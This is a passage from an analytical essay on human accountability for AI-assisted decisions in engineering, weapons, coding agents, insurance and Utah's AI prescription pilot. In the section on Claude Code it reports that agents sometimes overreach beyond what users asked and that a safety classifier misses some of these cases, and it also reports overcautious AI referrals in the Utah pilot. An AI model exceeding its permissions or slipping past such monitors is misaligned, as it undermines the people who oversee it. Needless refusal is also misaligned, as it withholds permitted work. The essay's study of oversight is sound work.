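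Florida's rules suggest how thorough such a check might need to be. An engineer who wants to reuse plans that another engineer has sealed must be able to show that she has recreated all the work behind them, including the calculations and site visits, though she needn't redraw the plans. If an AI's design required the same treatment, she would save the drafting time but little of the engineering time. Florida also makes engineers responsible for the results of any software they use. Under its definition of responsible charge, an engineer should also be able to answer questions about the decisions behind a design, such as why she chose the materials and the method of analysis.

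An engineer could probably use a very capable AI and still pass that test. She might set the loads and safety margins, choose the method of analysis, ask for twenty possible designs and pick one for reasons she can explain. She would have much more trouble passing if she gave the system a map of a river and received a finished bridge design.

She could not defend herself by saying that the AI is usually right. In an older opinion, Case 86-2, the ethics board found that a chief engineer acted unethically when he sealed plans without checking them in detail because he had confidence in the engineers he had hired. His confidence may well have been justified, and he could at least question those engineers about each decision.

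### Human judgement over the use of force

The US military's policy on autonomous weapons is more permissive than many people think. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets the basic rule that weapons with autonomous functions must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The policy, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. It covers weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves once somebody activates them, and semi-autonomous ones that attack only targets an operator has selected.

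The directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack. In 2021, an army colonel responsible for defences against drones said that existing policy required a human within the decision cycle to authorise each engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls him "simply wrong." In a 2018 paper for the UN weapons talks, the United States had explained that human judgement means broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it. The paper said that what is appropriate can vary with the weapon and the situation, and that a computer might perform some functions better than a person.

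The Phalanx gun on US warships, for example, can detect an incoming missile and fire at it automatically, because the crew may have only seconds. People exercise their judgement when they decide to switch it on in waters where anything approaching that fast is probably a missile. If an airliner might fly through the same area, the captain needs to know how the gun distinguishes airliners from missiles, or leave it off.

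The directive relies on a series of earlier checks rather than approval for each shot. Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, including against enemies who adapt. The weapon must be able to confine an attack to the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions. Operators need training, clear information about what the system is doing, and procedures for switching its functions on and off. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons twice, before development and again before use, though the deputy defence secretary can waive this in an urgent case. People who authorise or operate the weapons must follow the law of war. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart of the approval process and a new working group but no major limits.

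Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review, so the directive may miss the military version of the claims officer. If software proposes targets and an operator approves each one, the operator has formally selected them. The weapon would still count as semi-autonomous if she approved 200 a day based on a summary. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. That would make it harder to avoid scrutiny by placing a hurried person between two pieces of software.

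On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. In August the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, still listed the 2023 version in *DoW Issuances*. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum places accountability for military AI in the chain of command, not with outside regulators.

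A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid rewrite. He asked what would protect troops and allies if a new version sped up the use of weapons, shortened their testing or reduced commanders' ability to use their judgement. Faster use and shorter testing matter even if the phrase about human judgement stays the same. A commander can judge well where to send a weapon only if she knows how it behaves there, and she learns that mostly from the tests.

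Congress was also considering new rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a Senate draft that would require the Pentagon to examine whether using AI weakens essential military skills, much as the Polish study did with doctors who look for growths in the bowel. The House version was less specific, and it was uncertain whether the Senate's rules would become law.

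A developer and its military customer can disagree about whether a weapon is ready to act without approval for each attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports that Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said such weapons might prove critical for national defence but that current AI wasn't reliable enough to power them. The research service knew of no public evidence that the Pentagon was using any leading AI model this way. Better models could remove Amodei's objection, but not Sparrow's objection that nobody could fairly be held responsible for the killing.

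### The 2026 weapons talks

Other countries have tried for more than a decade to agree on an international standard through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In September 2026, a group of government experts finished three years of work on autonomous weapons. The group affirmed in its report that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

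Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, says that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text. The final version dropped references to a weapon's predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. A commander who can't predict what the weapon will do doesn't meet Matthias's knowledge condition, and if nobody can trace what it did, an investigator may be unable to tell whether she used it carelessly. A text that requires human judgement but not these properties leaves out much of what would make it fair to hold her responsible.

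The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do next. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reported that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Decisions need the agreement of all 128 members. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), they settled for two more years of talks to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and left open whether it would be binding.

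The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, while campaigners said it gave the technology time to get ahead of negotiations. Some observers want a separate process that no single country could veto. That could produce a stronger treaty, but the countries with the most advanced weapons might not join it. The law of war still governs attacks with autonomous weapons, and no treaty sets a specific level of human control over them.

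### When the tool is better than the person

Suppose the tool in each of these fields makes fewer mistakes than the professional who uses it. The bank's validator has the least difficulty, because her job was never to judge single cases better than the model. But if a model makes one serious mistake in 10,000 loans, she needs far more data to find a pattern in its mistakes, and an outcome such as a default may take years to appear. The senior manager above her has to understand those limits well enough to decide when to stop relying on the model.

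A lawyer can usefully check citations however good the AI becomes. If the AI invents one citation in 1,000 and each brief has 30, about 3 per cent of briefs will contain an invented case. A lawyer who looks up every citation will catch nearly all of the invented ones and almost never reject a real one, so her break-even point in the earlier arithmetic is close to zero. At two minutes a citation, she spends an average of 33 hours to find each invented one. Software connected to a legal database could do the same job in seconds, though she would still be responsible for the brief if the software failed.

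But if the AI reasons about the law better than the lawyer does, her changes to its argument may weaken the brief, just as the radiologists' changes made the knee diagnoses worse. Neither Rule 11 nor the ABA's opinion requires her to change anything to prove that she reviewed the brief. She has to be able to vouch for it, which she can do if she understands the argument, even if she couldn't have thought of it herself.

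Engineering rules require more of the reviewer, and better AI may put the most strain on them. Suppose a system designs a roof that uses 15 per cent less steel than any engineer would have tried. An engineer can test the design's strength with separate software and approximate calculations, and she may be right to trust the result. But if she can't explain the decisions behind the design, the responsible charge rule could prevent her from sealing it, even if it is safer than her own. Engineering boards could relax the rule for designs that pass strong independent tests, but they would then have to make sure that somebody had asked the right questions about the design, which nobody did for the walkway connections in Kansas City.

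The military directive's basic standard can stay the same even when a weapon outperforms a soldier. If a weapon identifies tanks more accurately than a soldier, a commander may let it choose among the tanks in a particular valley for the next hour. She can be worse than the weapon at recognising tanks, but she has to know whether refugees are using the road, whether the enemy has started to surrender, and whether anyone has tested the weapon in that kind of terrain. She can't learn any of this from an accuracy score measured on a test range, though future systems may help with the first two questions.

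## Keeping accountability without reviewing every decision

A commander who lets a weapon choose its targets among the tanks in a valley for an hour makes one decision that covers many attacks. Office workers who use AI agents also set a goal and leave the steps to a machine, but many agents ask permission before each step that might do damage. An agent tidying a company's files could ask eighty times in an afternoon.

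In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that this kind of supervision wears out supervisors. While doing their own work, they also have to follow the agent's plan, the tools it uses and what it has already changed, all of which may appear faster than they can read. So they take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct because it passed its tests. The paper bases its argument on earlier research and has no new experiment. It recommends pausing at important steps, adding displays that help people catch up, and rotating supervisors before they tire.

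### Approving an agent's actions

Claude Code is an agent from Anthropic that writes and runs software. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them.

To test whether people were attentive, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

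The company also gave the commands to a classifier, a separate AI model that blocks risky actions. The classifier stopped 937 of them (89 per cent) and missed 116. The testers had caught six of those 116, so using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89 to 89.6 per cent.

Anthropic sells the agent and benefits if customers can leave it running. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a mistake. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for was more common with manual approval (6.3 per cent) than with the classifier (2.4 per cent). But users chose between the two, and may have chosen differently for risky work. The experiment is better evidence, and its result is so one-sided that the testers' low stakes seem unlikely to explain all of it.

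In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default for most individual and team plans. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work. Some may just want something different, but people seem to engage more with an occasional decision about the whole task. Similarly, an insurer might get more from its claims officer by asking her to approve the rules for a new kind of claim than by asking her to approve 200 recommendations.

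Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, criticised having people repeatedly approve AI agents' actions in a June 2026 interview, The Register's *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*. He said reviewers start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job", and compared them to emergency-room staff who stop responding to alarms after too many false ones.

*Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) describes an alternative to reviewing every decision, called "accountability end to end". Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, and the logs record which employee it was acting for. If an agent's script causes an outage, that employee is responsible. Hembree points out that Amazon sells AI services and gains if customers stop requiring a person at every step. It is fair to hold the employee responsible only if she knew roughly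 what the agent might do and could limit its permissions.

The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that, after a series of outages, Amazon began requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* adds that Amazon linked only one incident directly to AI tools, and blamed an engineer who followed an agent's bad advice. A senior engineer can examine a proposed change as a whole without approving every step the agent took to produce it.

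### Reviewing only uncertain or high-stakes cases

The insurer could let the system decide most claims and send the officer only those with low-confidence predictions. Gaube and colleagues mention a similar division of work, in which an expert reviews borderline cases while developers monitor the system over time.

Suppose the system gets ten of 200 claims wrong, and the officer reads only the 20 with the lowest confidence scores. She now has 24 minutes for each. If those 20 include eight of the ten errors, she has a good chance of correcting most of them, and she should stay more attentive because two in five files need changing. But if the confidence scores are unrelated to accuracy, the 20 will contain one error on average, and the other nine will reach customers unreviewed.

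Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports tests of an earlier version of its classifier, which blocks dangerous actions by the agent. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions, but it let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Anthropic warned that the classifier does not replace careful human review when the stakes are high.

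An insurer can also choose cases by what is at stake, which doesn't require the system to detect its own mistakes. It might send the officer every refusal over $20,000 and every claim from a family that can't live at home. But a fixed sum is a crude measure of harm, because losing $2,000 could be worse for a poor customer than losing $20,000 would be for a rich one.

With exception review, a person still judges the claim, and someone is answerable for the decision before it takes effect, but only in the cases the insurer selects. The customers most at risk are those whose claims the system wrongly refuses with high confidence, for example because it learned a misreading of the flood exclusion from the insurer's own manual.

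### Random audits

To find confident mistakes, the insurer can have somebody re-examine a random sample of all its claims. If the sample contains no errors, a statistical shortcut called the rule of three puts the true error rate, with 95 per cent confidence, below about 3 divided by the number of cases checked. So 300 cases without an error put it below about 1 per cent, and 3,000 below about 0.1 per cent.

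The rule works because if the system were wrong 1 per cent of the time, the chance that 300 random cases would all be right is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9 per cent. A higher error rate would make a clean sample even less likely. One error among the 300 would raise the upper limit on the error rate from about 1 to about 1.6 per cent.

At ten minutes a case, 300 cases take 50 hours. Reviewing all 200 claims properly would take 33 hours every day. An audit is therefore affordable, but it has several weaknesses:

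- The rule assumes that the auditor recognises every error. If she misses half of them, 300 apparently clean cases show only that the error rate is below about 2 per cent.
- An average can hide a badly treated group. If 2 per cent of customers have an unusual policy, a sample of 300 will include about six of them. Six clean cases are compatible with an error rate of almost 40 per cent for that group, so the insurer should sample it more heavily.
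- Rare disasters need enormous samples. A hospital that wanted to show that its system prescribes a fatal overdose less than once in 10,000 prescriptions would need about 30,000 without one.
- The count has to start again after each major update to the system.

Audits suit the manager who answers for the whole system, because she can learn from them how often it fails. They would also give a public body some of the evidence it needs for the institutional oversight that Green proposes. But they do very little for individual customers. If the insurer audits 5 per cent of its claims, it will correct at most about 5 per cent of the errors, and the family with the flooded house will probably not be in the sample.

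### Human review on appeal

On appeal, a person would read that family's file and hear their side. UK law already includes human intervention on request among the safeguards for significant automated decisions. Few people ask for it, so it costs little to provide but also protects few people.

Suppose the system refuses 40 claims a day, four of them wrongly. If one in five of the wrongly refused customers appeals, and every appeal succeeds, an average of 3.2 wrong refusals a day still go uncorrected. Huq's doubts about who appeals apply here too, since the people with the strongest cases may lack the time, money or confidence to complain.

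Appeals also don't correct mistakes that give people what they asked for. Nobody appeals against a payment they weren't owed. That costs the insurer money, but in medicine the same gap can be dangerous. A patient whose tablets have become unsafe for her has no reason to complain when an AI renews the prescription.

For the same reasons, the number of successful appeals is a poor guide to a system's error rate. Appeals can still reveal a problem that a random audit would miss, such as six wrongly refused claims from the same street.

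An organisation can make appeals protect more people. The insurer could tell each customer which fact decided the claim, so that someone whose house the system wrongly recorded as unoccupied could see the mistake. It could also reopen refusals of large claims without waiting for a complaint. A welfare agency could keep paying a benefit until the deadline for an appeal has passed, which would prevent some of the harm instead of compensating for it later.

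### Machine-checked proof

For some kinds of work, a computer can check every case, so nobody has to review samples or file complaints. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released in November 2026 ran to 17 million lines, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities. No reviewer could read that much. Lean, the proof-checking software, tests each step against fixed rules of logic, so it doesn't matter whether the writer is a mathematician or an AI, or how trustworthy they are.

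People still had to confirm that Lean had checked the right statement. The hypothesis is about where a particular function equals zero. A correct proof about a slightly different function would also pass, and a proof that relied on an extra assumption might too. But people can do well at reading a short statement and the definitions behind it, and they have to do it only once.

This works because mathematicians can state the Riemann hypothesis exactly. Some of an insurer's rules can also be stated exactly, so a programmer could prove that the claims software never pays more than the policy limit, or never refuses a claim as late if the customer reported it within thirty days. But nobody can state exactly what makes a customer's account of a flood believable.

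An exact rule can also be the wrong rule. The woman who reported her flood on the fortieth day because she was in hospital would lose under the thirty-day deadline, and a proof would only confirm that the software had applied the deadline correctly. Michigan's unemployment agency could have proved that its staff and software averaged wages exactly as it intended, and it would still have accused people falsely. Proof, where possible, removes the need to check each result, but someone must still be accountable for the choice of rule.

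### Planted errors

Before replacing the officer with any of these arrangements, the insurer should find out how much she contributes. It can plant errors, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands, by attaching wrong recommendations to claims whose correct outcome it knows and mixing them into her queue. It then counts how many she corrects and stops any she misses before they reach a customer.

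If a reviewer finds 30 of 50 planted errors, her catch rate is 60 per cent. With only 50 errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 46 to 72 per cent. Narrowing it to about five percentage points either side would take around 370 planted errors.

Even a rough estimate of her catch rate can be enough to decide whether her review is worth keeping. Suppose the insurer also finds that she wrongly changes 2 per cent of correct recommendations. By the earlier error formula, her review corrects as many errors as it adds when the system's error rate is between 2.7 and 4.2 per cent, depending on her true catch rate. If audits put the system's error rate below 1 per cent, she is almost certainly making decisions less accurate overall, wherever in the interval her catch rate lies. If they put it at 3 per cent, the insurer needs to plant more errors to narrow the interval before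 it decides.

The planted errors have to resemble real ones. An officer who notices every claim with the wrong customer's name on it may still miss a misread exclusion, so the best errors to plant are based on mistakes that audits have already found. The insurer should also plant them sparingly. Planting fifty among one day's 200 claims would make a quarter of the queue wrong, and anybody would start paying attention, whereas planting one a day for ten weeks would barely change the job. Neither method can measure how well she catches a kind of mistake that nobody at the insurer has recognised yet.

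### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has begun a trial meant to withdraw human review in stages. In the trial, Doctronic, a health technology company, uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. State and federal laws don't technically allow this, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

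The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The AI asks patients about side effects, other medicines and changes in their health. It can't start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled drug, and it must pass complicated cases to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. The last column of the table below applies the rule of three, assuming that each patient has one renewal and that doctors recognise every error.

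| Phase | Patients | What a doctor reviews | Error rate that a clean record would rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives the renewal | Above about 1.2% |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | Above about 0.3% |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5 to 10% of renewals each month | Above 3 to 6%, after a month with 1,000 renewals |

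The third phase would combine exception review, random audits and appeals. The plan is sensible, but its review protocol lists things to measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, without setting the figures required to move to the next phase. The state can cancel the pilot at any time, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says Doctronic must show consistent safety before each step. Without a figure agreed beforehand, though, officials could decide after seeing the results that they were good enough.

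That letter was a reply to the state's medical licensing board. In April, 11 of the board's 14 members called for the pilot's suspension, and the board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused to suspend the pilot because a doctor was still approving every renewal. The American College of Physicians objects to the later phases, arguing that a request for more tablets may give a doctor the chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. That is a good argument against automatic renewal if doctors use that chance, but according to Doctronic's proposal, they often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. The pilot has no comparison group that would show which process is safer.

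Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. It referred the patient to a doctor in the other 28 per cent, and the reviewers thought 31 per cent of these referrals were too cautious.

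Doctronic also reports a higher figure of 97 per cent, the share of cases in which at least one of two doctors approved the renewal. But the second doctor saw only cases in which the first had wanted more information, so a second opinion could only raise the score. Second doctors might have questioned some of the renewals that the first ones approved, had they checked those too. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, makes a fairer comparison, reporting that reviewers agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other.

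The doctors' agreement with the AI still doesn't prove that the renewals were safe. They worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI had collected. If the AI failed to ask about dizziness, the doctor would probably approve the renewal too. Planting errors in some cases would test whether doctors notice such gaps, but the protocol doesn't call for this. The state has started an independent evaluation.

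About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic's own analyses rated disagreements between doctors and the AI as minor-to-moderate risks at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, and the office didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits. The pilot was still in phase one in August 2026. Fierce Healthcare describes phase two as a check of 10 per cent of cases, which would be much weaker than the agreement's review of every decision for 1,000 patients.

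It is less clear who will answer for a harmful renewal once doctors stop approving each one. Under the agreement, the state won't discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI authorised. This is fair to doctors who never saw the case and avoids making them a moral crumple zone, but it means the doctor named on the prescription has little professional responsibility for it. Injured patients can still sue. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't settled whether the company would bear the responsibility that normally falls on a signing doctor. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, so there may be money to pay a claim.

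Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors found many of its referrals too cautious. That would save patients some unnecessary delays, but the system would then approve cases it used to send to a doctor. Its earlier safety record is weak evidence about those cases, so the state would have good reason to start counting the first 250 patients again.
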